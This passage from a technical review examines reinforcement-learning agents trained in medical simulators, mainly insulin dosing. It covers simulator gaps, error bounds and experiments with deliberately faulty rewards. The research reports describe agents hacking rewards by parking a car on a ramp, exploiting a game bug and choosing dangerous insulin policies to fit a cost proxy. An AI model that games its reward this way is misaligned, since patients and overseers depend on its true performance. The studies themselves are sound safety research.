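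Dalla Man and colleagues checked the strengthening effect on 32 people with type 1 diabetes, whose glucose fell under controlled conditions to 50 mg/dL. They had no tracer data, so they fitted a simpler model to the readings down to 60 and used it to predict the rest. As they expected, the predictions were too low, because the simpler model had no glucagon response. The result is consistent with the new equations, but it doesn't measure the full simulator's accuracy at 50 and provides no evidence for lower readings, although Fox and colleagues' insulin agent trained in runs that continued down to 10.

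In both versions of the simulator, a patient's constants stay the same all day, so the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast and at dinner. Dalla Man and colleagues write that they validated both versions for a single meal only and that results for several meals "would not be realistic", but ten-day training runs contain dozens of meals.

*The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day* (Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues, 2018) describes the next version, which extended the valid range to one day. This version added daily patterns of insulin sensitivity, the early-morning rise in glucose, newer insulins and new models of sensor error. The evidence for the daily patterns is thin. In his thesis, Visentin sorted 20 patients into seven patterns, about three per pattern. Some researchers kept using older software. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based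 Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies for Patients With Type 1 Diabetes* used a version in which insulin sensitivity never changes.

Several everyday influences on glucose are still missing or improvised:

- **Exercise.** UVA/Padova doesn't model it, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*. A different simulator does, using data from 20 patients.
- **Illness.** Researchers add their own. In *Multivariate learning framework for long-term adaptation in the artificial pancreas*, a simulated patient sometimes falls ill for up to five days, and insulin sensitivity rises or falls with equal probability.
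- **Stress.** The 2018 upgrades include no model of it.
- **Day-to-day variation.** Researchers represent it as random noise, and they disagree about the amount. The *Multivariate learning framework* study varied insulin sensitivity evenly within 5% of its normal value. *In silico design and validation of a time-varying PID controller* used noise with a standard deviation of 20%, about seven times the spread.

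These gaps affect what an agent learns. Exercise makes the body more sensitive to insulin, so a dose that is safe at rest can be dangerous during a run. If the simulated patients never exercise, training doesn't reward the agent for leaving a safety margin for exercise.

### Too narrow a population

Random draws of constants sometimes produce physiologically impossible patients, so Dalla Man and colleagues discard virtual patients whose combination of constants falls outside the 95th percentile, and adults for whom one unit of insulin covers more than 30 grams of carbohydrate. The second rule removes people who need very little insulin, for whom an overdose is especially dangerous.

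Pregnancy is missing too. Breakthrough T1D, a diabetes charity, describes a project to build a pregnancy version of UVA/Padova, because insulin needs change as pregnancy progresses. Studies can also leave out patients the simulator does include. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* used Simglucose, an open-source copy of UVA/Padova with ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children, but tested its agent only on the adults and children.

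The Pulse Physiology Engine simulates far more of the body, but its published validation summary covers only two simulated patients, a standard man and a standard woman. Kitware compares the engine's pressures, flows, volumes and other values with published measurements and expert opinion. It rates a result good if the trend is right and the value is generally within 10% of the expected one, fair if the trend is right and the value is within 30%, and bad if the trend is wrong and the error is generally larger.

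| | Checks | Good | Fair | Bad | Bad results among kidney checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard man | 479 | 393 | 58 | 28 | 21 of 129 |
| Standard woman | 479 | 378 | 48 | 53 | 41 of 129 |

None of the heart and circulation checks came out bad for either simulated patient. An agent that adjusts blood pressure over an hour therefore relies on a better-tested part of Pulse than one that manages fluids for days, because fluid balance depends on the kidneys. The hormone system and the gut get one check each. Kitware also checks the response to individual actions, such as giving a drug, but an agent may take hundreds in a row.

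### Sensors, schedules and obedient patients

Liventsev and colleagues built a deliberately simple simulator called HeartPole, in which a creative professional decides every half hour whether to work, drink coffee, drink beer or sleep. The agent sees the person's exact alertness, hypertension and intoxication, whereas real measurements are noisy, late or missing. The same researchers' emergency simulator, Auto-ALS, is more realistic in this respect. Its agent finds out that a patient has vomit in the airway only if it checks the airway, and each finding counts for less as it ages.

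Sensor delay alone can make a good policy unsafe. In UVA/Padova, glucose under the skin, where the sensor sits, lags behind glucose in the blood. If the time constant of that lag is ten minutes and blood glucose is falling steadily by 2 mg/dL a minute, the sensor reads 20 mg/dL too high. An agent trained on exact blood values might let glucose fall to 75 before reacting, but by the time the delayed sensor read 75, blood glucose would already be 55.

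HeartPole's half-hourly decisions are also more regularly timed than care on a ward. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* that how fast a body clears a drug changes over time, and that in intensive care a dose given on schedule can still come too late. An agent that has only seen evenly spaced steps may treat readings taken two hours apart as if they were half an hour apart, and so misjudge how fast the patient is changing.

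UVA/Padova takes meals and insulin doses as inputs, so unless a researcher adds a model of behaviour, the simulated patient gets every dose as entered. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* describes a model of when patients check their glucose and how they decide on treatment. Without a model like this, an agent can learn a plan that works only if the patient never forgets. Someone who remembers each dose 90% of the time will take all three of a day's doses on only 73% of days. Pharmacologists do model missed doses, and Gong and colleagues list simulations used to work out what to do after a missed dose of topiramate, an epilepsy drug.

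### Treatments that nobody checked

A simulator will usually return an answer for any dose, including doses far from those its developers checked against patient data. Visentin added inhaled insulin to UVA/Padova and compared the result with data from patients who took a dose matched to their needs as they ate 50 grams of carbohydrate. He then ran more than 20,000 simulated meals with doses from 10 to 80 units, some of them split or given after the meal. The runs were meant to help design clinical studies, which is a sensible use, but an agent trained on them would rely on equations that nobody had tested at most of those doses and times.

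GraphSim, another of Liventsev and colleagues' simulators, is built from intensive-care records. It merges similar patient states into one and links the merged states by the treatments doctors gave. When an agent picks a treatment that isn't in the records for that state, GraphSim substitutes a recorded one, and is more likely to use those closest to the agent's choice. An overdose that no doctor gave can therefore have the same result as the highest recorded dose.

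Virtu-ALS, a training program for junior emergency staff, doesn't carry out any decision that breaks the standard protocol. It records a mistake instead of simulating how the patient would respond. An agent could learn the protocol from this program, but it couldn't discover whether another treatment works better.

### Liventsev and colleagues' comparison

Liventsev and colleagues compared six simulators: Simglucose, the sepsis simulator GYMIC, Virtu-ALS, and their own Auto-ALS, HeartPole and GraphSim. They argue that a simulator must be accurate if it is used to discover treatments, but not if it is used as a benchmark for learning algorithms.

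They name two common biases. Sampling bias comes from unrepresentative data. MIMIC-IV, which they call the largest available set of records, comes from one hospital in Boston. Confirmation bias, which they consider more serious, arises when developers build a simulator that rewards accepted practice and punishes alternatives, as in Virtu-ALS.

On their account, GYMIC overfits extremely, reproducing chance patterns in its training data as if they were facts about patients. As one result, certain rare treatments cure every simulated patient. GYMIC's developers tried compressing the 46 patient measurements into a smaller set of learned features, but the problem remained. They also proposed a reward term that penalizes strong treatment. Liventsev and colleagues call this confirmation bias, though a necessary step given the overfitting. The penalty changes the reward to compensate for a fault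 in the simulator, but GYMIC's predictions remain as wrong as before. A large enough penalty will make the agent avoid the false cures, but also strong treatment for patients who need it.

The comparison ranks GraphSim as the most accurate of the six simulators, based on the size and source of each simulator's data and on its known biases. The paper recommends testing predictions against records held back from training, but it reports no prediction errors on such records for any of the six. It also gives UVA/Padova's sample as 32 people, which counts only the volunteers in the low-glucose study.

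GraphSim may well share GYMIC's weakness, since both use about 40,000 samples from the MIMIC records. Suppose two patients have similar measurements, one gets a high dose and lives, and the other gets a low dose and dies. If GraphSim merges their states, the high dose saves every simulated patient who reaches that state, even if the second patient died of something the measurements didn't show.

### How small errors add up

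The *simulation lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much a policy's value (its expected return) in the simulator can differ from its real value. It measures the simulator's error at each step by the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event at the next step. If a patient has a 3% chance of cardiac arrest in the next hour and the simulator puts it at 2%, the distance is at least 1%.

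Suppose this distance is never more than ε and every reward lies between 0 and 1. No return can then exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so getting the next state wrong with probability ε changes the value by at most γε ÷ (1 − γ). The later steps can go wrong in the same way. If Δ is the largest possible gap between simulated and real value, then

Δ ≤ γε ÷ (1 − γ) + γΔ

and therefore

Δ ≤ γε ÷ (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 ÷ 0.0001 = 99, and the highest possible return is 100. A policy that scores 100 in the simulator is therefore guaranteed a real value of only 1. The bound is much tighter for shorter horizons. With γ = 0.9, the same 1% error gives a bound of 0.9 out of a possible 10.

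The bound is pessimistic, but a simple omission gets halfway there. Imagine a drug that keeps a patient stable, with a reward of 1 per step, and that in reality also has a 1% chance per step of killing him. If the simulator leaves out this side effect, it gives the policy a value of 100. The real value is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.25. (A sharper version of the proof, which follows the simulated and real patients until they first differ, shows that a 1% error can't do more damage than this.)

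Errors of this size are hard to rule out. To be 95% confident that a treatment's risk of death is below 1% per step, researchers would need about 300 steps without a death, all from similar patients on that treatment.

The lemma also requires the error to be small in the situations the policy reaches and for the treatments it chooses, but tests against hospital records usually average the error over what doctors did. Suppose doctors gave a certain treatment in 1% of cases. A model could be completely wrong about that treatment, perfect about everything else, and still have an average error of 1%. If the model overstates the treatment's benefits, an agent will learn to give it all the time, and the error at each step will then be 100%.

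### Why the best score is usually too high

Training compares many policies and keeps the ones that score well. A policy can score well because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it, so the selected policies' scores tend to be too high even if the simulator's errors average out to zero.

Suppose an agent is choosing among 100 policies that would each save 70% of patients and one that would save 80%. The simulator scores the better policy correctly, but its scores for the others have random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest simulated score among the 100 will be about 82.5% on average. There is a 90% chance that at least one of them scores above 80%, and the agent then chooses a policy that saves only 70%. With ten inferior policies instead of 100, the chance is 21%, so a more thorough search makes the wrong choice more likely.

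This example treats the errors as independent, but similar policies tend to share errors, so searching a million near-copies is less dangerous than searching a million unrelated policies. However, training moves step by step towards higher scores rather than sampling policies at random. If a fault in the simulator raises the scores of some policies, training will move towards those policies.

GYMIC's miracle cures are an example of the same effect. If a treatment kills 20% of patients and only five patients received it, there is a 33% chance that all five lived. Among 20 such treatments, six or seven would look perfect, and an agent would choose from those.

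Rerunning the winning policy in the same simulator reduces only the effect of chance, because the simulator's errors stay the same in every run. A second simulator can help if its errors are different, but two simulators fitted to the same 204 people may well have the same ones.

### When a crude simulator ranks policies correctly

A developer choosing between two insulin controllers needs to know only which is better, and a crude simulator may be good enough for that. If it overstates every controller's score by 10 points, the ranking doesn't change. If its error varies between controllers but never exceeds δ in either direction, it will correctly rank any two whose real values differ by more than 2δ. The top-scoring controller will then be at most 2δ worse than the best.

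The argument fails when the error depends on the policy. Suppose a simulator without exercise gives an aggressive controller 78% time in range and a cautious one 74%. In real life, exercise might lower time in range by 10 points under the aggressive controller, because that controller keeps more insulin active in the body, and by 3 points under the cautious one. The real figures would then be 68% and 71%, so the simulator's ranking would be wrong. Oberst and Sontag's fitted model, which left out glucose, had the same kind of error.

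A crude simulator is therefore most trustworthy for comparing a few similar policies that people chose before seeing any scores, when there is no reason to think that one of them depends more than the others on a known gap in the simulator. Two settings of the same controller might qualify. The simulator is less trustworthy for judging a policy that an agent found by training in it, because training favoured anything that raised the score, including exploiting the simulator's mistakes. Developers can also use crude simulators to reject designs. They will sometimes reject a good one, but that mostly wastes their time, while approving a bad one can hurt a patient.

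Liventsev and colleagues recommend biased simulators for comparing learning algorithms because the developers already know which treatment the simulator favours and can check whether an algorithm found it. Their argument needs a similar condition, that researchers make this check as well as comparing scores. Otherwise, the algorithm that comes first may be the one that best exploited the simulator's faults.

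## Simulator experiments with a deliberately wrong reward

To measure reward hacking, researchers need to score a policy on the true objective. No clinic can provide that score, but in a simulator researchers can define the true objective themselves. They write one reward to serve as the true objective and a second with a known fault, train the agent on the faulty reward, and score the final policy on both. If the score on the faulty reward rises while the score on the true one falls, the agent has exploited the fault, and the size of that fall measures the damage.

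Three research groups have tested a deliberately wrong reward in the insulin environment from the first section, in which Fox and colleagues' agent sets a dose every five minutes. The groups kept the simulated patient and changed the reward.

### Trade-offs inside a risk index

Even a reward built only from glucose readings contains choices that a clinician might dispute. Kovatchev and colleagues published one risk index in 2000:

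risk = 10 × f², where f = 1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)

G is glucose in mg/dL. When G is 70, ln G is 4.248, which becomes 4.797 when raised to the power 1.084, so f is −0.881 and the risk is about 7.8. When G is 180, f is +0.879 and the risk is about 7.7. The risk is therefore almost the same at both ends of the normal target range, and it is zero near 112.

Fox and colleagues' reward, whose formula appears in the first section, uses a variant named after Magni that penalizes lows more heavily.

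| Glucose (mg/dL) | 50 | 70 | 112 | 180 | 250 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovatchev index | 22.5 | 7.8 | 0 | 7.7 | 22.4 | 34.0 |
| Magni variant | 50.2 | 22.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 15.8 | 26.9 |

When the indices are used as rewards, and ignoring discounting, an hour at a glucose of 50 carries the same penalty as about three hours at 180 on the Kovatchev index and 16 hours on the Magni variant. Suppose a larger dose would lower glucose quickly but cause an hour at 50, while a smaller dose would leave it at 180 for five hours. Although both indices are reasonable summaries of danger, the Kovatchev agent would pick the larger dose and the Magni agent the smaller one.

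### Health as the proxy, cost as the truth

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit a wrong reward more. The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards for simulators of road traffic, COVID restrictions, an Atari game and insulin dosing. Some rewards put the wrong weights on the right aims, some measured an aim by the wrong quantity, and one measured an aim over too small an area. The researchers then varied the width and depth of the agents' neural networks, which changed the number of parameters by two to four orders of magnitude.

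In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a highway. It was rewarded for a high average speed, a proxy for the true objective of a short average commute. Agents with small networks merged the car, which slowed the others slightly. Agents with larger networks parked it on the ramp, so highway traffic never had to slow down but everyone on the ramp was stuck. The true reward dropped sharply at a particular network size, a change that Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

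The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the fall was sudden. In the fifth, insulin dosing, it declined as networks grew, with no sudden change of behavior that might have alerted a developer.

In that experiment, the proxy was a glucose risk index, and the true objective was the expected cost of treatment to a patient short of money. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. The larger networks reduced the risk of low glucose further but gave more insulin, and the total cost rose. At those prices, an emergency visit costs the same as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have given more than 4,200 extra units for each visit they prevented.

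This finding depends on the price of insulin. A policy that prevents some emergency visits but uses more insulin is cheaper if the price of insulin is low enough. The agent would then no longer count as having hacked its reward, even though it doses the simulated patient in the same way.

To check whether the nine proxies were simply bad ones, Pan and colleagues ran each policy 30 times and correlated its proxy and true scores. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even for agents that had hacked the reward. Both results are possible because the correlation compares only runs of the same policy, and a change of policy can lower the true score on all of its runs.

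They also tried to detect hacking without access to the true reward, by comparing a suspect policy's actions with those of a trusted one. On the COVID task, one detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 88% of the time, and another did so only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, and none of the tasks involved insulin.

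In the Atari experiment, the agent flew a plane and earned reward for surviving while shooting little. Some agents found a bug, which nobody had introduced deliberately, that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock ran on. This earned them a high score. Correcting the reward would not fix the bug.

### A definition based on current behavior

Average speed seemed a sensible reward because, when people drive normally, faster traffic and shorter commutes go together. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based a definition of reward hacking on this observation. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary driving or current medical practice. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair. A reward is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive when state-action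 pairs are weighted by the base policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The definition excludes rewards that were never plausible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It also sets a threshold, so a mediocre policy that still beats current practice doesn't count as hacking. Pan and colleagues measured a decline from small networks to large ones, which isn't enough on its own to count as hacking.

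Clinical scores fit the definition well. Under ordinary care, a low SOFA score is correlated with survival, so a reward for low SOFA is a correlated proxy. An agent hacks this reward if it lowers the score by stopping noradrenaline early and more patients die than under the doctors' care.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a limit on how badly a correlated proxy can mislead:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

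Both gains are improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. Chi-squared (χ²) measures how unusual the new policy's states and actions are under the base policy. It is the new policy's share of time in each state-action pair divided by the base policy's share, minus 1, averaged over the new policy's time. If the new policy visits any pair that the base policy never does, the theorem gives no guarantee.

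The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them P (proxy) and T (true). Then

P = rT + √(1 − r²) × E

where E is the part of the proxy that has nothing to do with the true reward. It also has mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging over the new policy's time gives

proxy gain = r × true gain + √(1 − r²) × (average of E)

The proxy can therefore be misleading only if the new policy tends to reach situations where E is high. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of E to at most √χ². Substituting this limit and rearranging gives the theorem.

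If r = 0.8, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6. Suppose the proxy gain is one standard deviation. If the new policy spends all its time in situations that take up half of the base policy's time, χ² is 1 and the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. If those situations take up only a fifth of the base policy's time, χ² is 4 and the bound is (1 − 1.2) ÷ 0.8 = −0.25, so the patient may be worse off. If they take up only 1%, then even with a correlation of 0.99, the bound is positive only when the proxy gain exceeds 1.4 standard deviations.

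The remedy, which follows from the formula, is to have the agent maximize the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Because χ² cannot be computed directly for a large simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's steps from the base policy's. The agent's penalty for a step increases with the network's confidence that the step came from the new policy.

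A simpler and more common method penalizes differences between the two policies' *actions* in the same state. This is a weak safeguard for insulin. A policy that gives slightly less at every step differs little from the base policy at any one step, but over 288 steps a day the shortfall adds up and glucose drifts far out of range. A penalty on occupancy increases with that drift. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on actions can't guarantee an improvement in general, however the designer scales them.

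### Cost as the proxy, health as the truth

In their insulin experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues made health risk the true objective and used a proxy that favored saving money on insulin. The base policy was a neural network trained to imitate a conventional insulin controller. They report the median true reward from five repeats. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which later used the same environment, gives the episode length as 5,760 steps, or 20 days. The last column divides by that number, as a rough guide.

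| Policy | True reward | Per step |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the cost proxy alone | −599,000 | −104 |
| Best result with a penalty on actions | −73,400 | −12.7 |
| Base policy | −72,600 | −12.6 |
| Best result with a penalty on occupancy | −47,600 | −8.3 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43,400 | −7.5 |

The cost-trained agent did about eight times as badly as the base controller it started from. If the total includes no separate penalty for death, its 104 per step matches the risk that either glucose index assigns to a steady reading of a little over 600 mg/dL. With the occupancy penalty, the agent trained on the same wrong reward achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. With even the best penalty on actions, it did slightly worse than the base controller.

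That 86% comes from the best of seven penalty strengths, and Laidlaw and colleagues needed the true reward to pick it. The strengths spanned a hundredfold range, and three of them beat the base policy. At the setting just weaker than those three, the agent scored −93,300. At the strongest setting it scored −113,300, although a strong penalty should keep the agent close to the base policy. The theory does prescribe a strength, but it depends on r, and calculating r also requires the true reward, which a hospital would train on directly if it had it.

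### Repairing the reward with preferences

The occupancy penalty leaves the faulty reward as it is and limits how far the agent can pursue it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead try to correct the reward, with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect runs from that policy and from a fixed reference policy.
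3. Ask a judge which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a correction, which the program adds to the original reward, so that the total agrees with the judge.

Many corrections would fit the judge's preferences, so the method favors small ones. If the original reward already ranked a pair of runs correctly, the method keeps the correction near zero for both. If it ranked them incorrectly, the method keeps the correction near zero only for the preferred run, and so mostly lowers the reward of the rejected one.

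Suppose there are four treatments, A to D. The faulty reward ranks A first and D second, and the reference policy always gives C. The judge prefers C to A, so the correction moves A below C, and the agent switches to D. If D is the best treatment, one comparison has fixed the reward. If B is the best, the method can get stuck on D, which is better than the reference policy's choice but not the best available. The judge prefers D to C and the reward already ranks D above C, so nothing prompts the agent to try B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give both cases.

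The insulin experiment again used cost as the proxy reward and health risk as the true reward. Each round compared 39 samples from the agent with 39 from the reference policy, giving 1,521 pairs. The repaired reward produced policies that outperformed the reference. In a check with nine repeats, PBRR significantly outperformed each of the four other preference-based methods in at least one round, and none of them significantly outperformed it after the first round of preferences. The same was true of the COVID task and a small grid puzzle, but in the traffic task its lead over some of the other methods wasn't significant.

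When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new insulin agents on the repaired reward, the agents did nearly as well as possible at first, then got worse once training ran well beyond the length used during the repair. The preferences had corrected the faults that a lightly trained agent could find. They advise stopping at the original length, which was 150 batches of 10,000 steps, or 1.5 million steps, compared with 50 million in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment.

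The judge was also a program. It computed the true return of each run and usually preferred the run with the higher return, with a chance of error that shrank as the gap grew. If two runs differ by a steady 0.05 per step on the risk index, the difference adds up to about 5 points of discounted return, and the program picks the better run 99.3% of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested noisier judgments only in the grid puzzle. A slight increase in noise did not hurt performance, but doubling the noise setting did. With doubled noise, a judge that had been right 90% of the time on a given pair would be right 75% of the time.

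A diabetes specialist would have a much harder job. Each insulin sample lasts up to 1,920 steps, or almost a week, so each round requires comparing 1,521 pairs of week-long glucose traces. At a minute a pair, that takes about 25 hours. The specialist would also judge the traces differently from the program, which discounts rewards by 0.99 per step. About 94% of the program's weight therefore falls on the first day, and a dangerous low on day five hardly counts. The program could also rank an early death higher, because the rewards after it are zero, unless the true reward penalizes death.

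### Who decides which reward is true

The proxy reward and the true reward in the insulin experiment switched roles between 2022 and 2024. Pan and colleagues train on health risk and score on cost. Laidlaw and colleagues do the reverse, as do Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, although the latter describe their insulin set-up as the same as in both earlier papers. Pan and colleagues aren't entirely consistent either, since their summary table gives the objective as minimizing health risk, while their discussion treats cost as the true reward.

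Because of the swap, a policy that spends more on insulin and reduces dangerously low blood sugar counts as reward hacking in the 2022 experiment but as good treatment in the later ones. Running the simulator cannot show which description is right, because the researchers chose the true reward beforehand.

In the 2022 version, Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who can't comfortably pay for the safest plan. If that patient skips doses because of the bill, the expensive policy will leave them less healthy than the simulator predicts. Cost then belongs in the true objective even for a doctor who cares only about health.

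However, their cost measure would be terrible to optimize because it counts only the cost of insulin and of emergency visits for low glucose. A patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin would incur neither cost but would die. Laidlaw and colleagues' result shows roughly what happens when an agent pursues savings of this kind. Cost measures and clinical scores can be good enough to compare two sensible policies and still be dangerous as training targets.

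Using preferences still leaves a choice of objective, because someone has to decide whose preferences to use. If a patient pays for his own insulin, he, his doctor and his insurer might rank the same two weeks differently, and PBRR would then produce a different reward for each of them.

### From planted faults to accidental ones

These experiments show that an agent trained on a plausible reward can learn very bad treatment, and that the damage can wipe out everything a conventional controller achieves. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens. Laidlaw and colleagues report choosing their training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking would occur when no penalty was applied, which is a sensible way to test a remedy but doesn't show how common hacking is. Even among the nine faults that Pan and colleagues planted, four did no harm.

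A planted fault is also unusually simple, because the experimenters know which term they removed and keep the full reward for scoring. Fox and colleagues had no second reward for comparison when they found that their agent could gain from an early death, so they had to notice the behavior and recognize it as wrong. A designer who doesn't realize that SOFA counts noradrenaline as a sign of illness will probably leave the same error in any measure used as a check.

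The true score in all these experiments also comes from the simulator, so it has the same gaps, such as the lack of exercise. Improving the reward also doesn't establish how well a policy will do on virtual patients it wasn't trained on.

The occupancy penalty needs a tolerable base policy, and medicine has one because doctors already treat these patients. For insulin pumps, the base policy is a controller that anyone can run in the simulator. On a hospital ward, it exists only as records of what doctors did, so researchers would first have to fit a model of the doctors' decisions. The penalty would also discourage treatments that doctors rarely give, including any that are better than current practice. PBRR depends less on the reference policy. Its results were largely unchanged when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a randomly initialized network as the reference. Such a network could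 be used only in a simulator, because it would be unacceptable to let it treat patients on a ward.

The occupancy penalty also works only if the agent's harmful behavior looks unusual, which it may not in hospital data. Good doctors rarely stop noradrenaline in a patient who still needs it, so in principle the penalty for doing so should be high. But doctors often stop the drug in patients who have recovered, and the recorded blood pressure may be 72 in both cases. If the records omit the information the doctor used to judge that one patient was ready, the two decisions look the same, and the agent can stop the drug for both without a penalty.

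## Simulator experiments in which the patient or the timing changes

An agent trained with a sound reward can still perform poorly on patients who differ from the one it trained on. A difference between the conditions of training and use is called a distribution shift. Researchers can measure its effect in a simulator by keeping the reward fixed and changing either the virtual patient or how often the agent can act.

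### One training patient, nine new ones

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms designed for safety. All eight use constrained learning, in which the agent maximizes its return while keeping a second total, called the cost, below a fixed limit on average. The cost here came mainly from glucose outside 70 to 180 mg/dL, with a steeper penalty for low glucose.

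The simulator adds exercise, daily rhythms and type 2 diabetes (in which the body responds weakly to insulin) to the UVA/Padova equations. Background insulin is fixed, and every five minutes the agent can recommend an extra dose, a meal or both. Kwon and colleagues studied three treatment settings (type 1 with a pump, type 2 with a pump, type 2 without one) and three age groups. For each combination, they trained the agent on one virtual patient for 5 million steps, about 48 years of five-minute decisions, then tested it on nine patients not used in training.

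| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
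| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety targets. Seven of the algorithms met both targets on the training patient and missed both on the new ones, a loss that Kwon and colleagues call the safety generalization gap. For CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization), the gap is about two and a half hours of time in range a day. The result is consistent with the theory behind constrained learning, because the limit applies only to the average cost in the training patient.

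PCPO did slightly better on the new patients, but it had kept its training patient in range only 37% of the time, which Kwon and colleagues attribute to failed training. Because PCPO never learned to treat the first patient, its performance had little room to drop on the others.

The agents trained on one-day episodes but were tested over seven days. Kwon and colleagues used seven-day tests for both the training patient and the new patients, so the longer run alone can't explain the difference in scores between them. It could still hurt performance more in an unfamiliar patient, where small errors might build up faster. Separating the effect of the longer run from that of the new patient would require one-day scores on the new patients, which the paper doesn't give.

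A bigger uncertainty is whether the new patients are harder to treat. If an agent trained directly on them could reach only 80%, about 3 of CPO's 10.6 lost points would come from testing it on patients it wasn't trained on, and the rest from the new patients being harder to treat. Kwon and colleagues didn't train agents on the new patients for comparison. They also used only one training patient per age group, so a single easy patient could have a large effect on the result.

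### A shield that looks two hours ahead

The same researchers tried to recover the lost safety without retraining. Their remedy is a shield, a separate check that blocks or discourages an action when it predicts harm. At each five-minute step it works as follows:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield strongly favors a rescue snack, such as 15 grams of carbohydrate, and penalizes all extra insulin.
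2. If glucose is between 60 and 80, the shield makes no prediction.
3. If glucose is 80 or higher, the shield takes the few insulin doses that the agent is most likely to choose, pairs each with every available meal size, and predicts the next two hours of glucose for each pair.
4. It penalizes a pair if the predicted glucose drops below 80 or rises above an upper threshold set a little under 180.
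5. If it flags no pair, the agent's choice stands.

A fixed rule also discourages all but the two lowest dose settings while glucose is between 70 and 180.

The predictions come from a neural network that has learned a set of typical glucose curves. For each new patient, a regression finds the mixture of curves that best fits that patient's recent readings, so the network adapts without further training. This tailoring reduced the prediction error by only 1% to 10%, depending on the group, compared with using one fixed mixture for each type of diabetes.

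Kwon and colleagues prove that the shield keeps the true glucose at or above 70 during the two hours with probability at least 1 − α if two conditions hold. First, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction never exceeds the true glucose by more than ε during that time. Second, the shield permits an action only when the predicted minimum is at least 70 + ε. The proof subtracts the largest possible overestimate from the predicted minimum. For example, if ε = 10 and the error bound holds, a predicted minimum of 80 means the true glucose is at least 70.

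The guarantee's usefulness therefore depends on whether the predictor is that accurate. Kwon and colleagues chose a margin of 10 because it is roughly twice the predictor's root-mean-square error of 4.4 on held-out data. In another test on unseen data, the mean error was much larger: about 30 (apparently in mg/dL) for children with type 1 diabetes, 13 for adults with type 1, and above 10 in five of the nine groups. The theorem also concerns the worst overestimate in two hours, which can be far larger than the mean error. The theorem still holds for those groups, but α may be too large for the guarantee to be much use.

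The condition also has to hold for every dose in every situation. A predictor could be right 95% of the time overall and still overestimate glucose after nearly every large dose, and the shield would then let those doses through.

Even so, the shield improved most of the agents. The largest gains came in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where it raised time in range by 13.5 points for CPO and 14.2 for PPO-Lag. The paper's abstract reports these gains as "13–14%". Pooled across all three settings, the gains ranged from 1.3 to 9.2 points. For type 1 diabetes, Kwon and colleagues report an average gain of 6.08 points, but the average across all eight algorithms in their table is 4.5. The higher figure is close to the average for the six that improved.

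They also compared it with a shield that follows fixed rules, such as stopping extra insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling. These are the results for CPO in type 1 diabetes:

| | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| Fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| Predictive shield | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |

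The predictive shield has the best time in range and risk index, but three times as many lows as the fixed rules. A clinician who worries most about severe lows at night might prefer the fixed rules, although Kwon and colleagues count the fixed rules' results as a failure.

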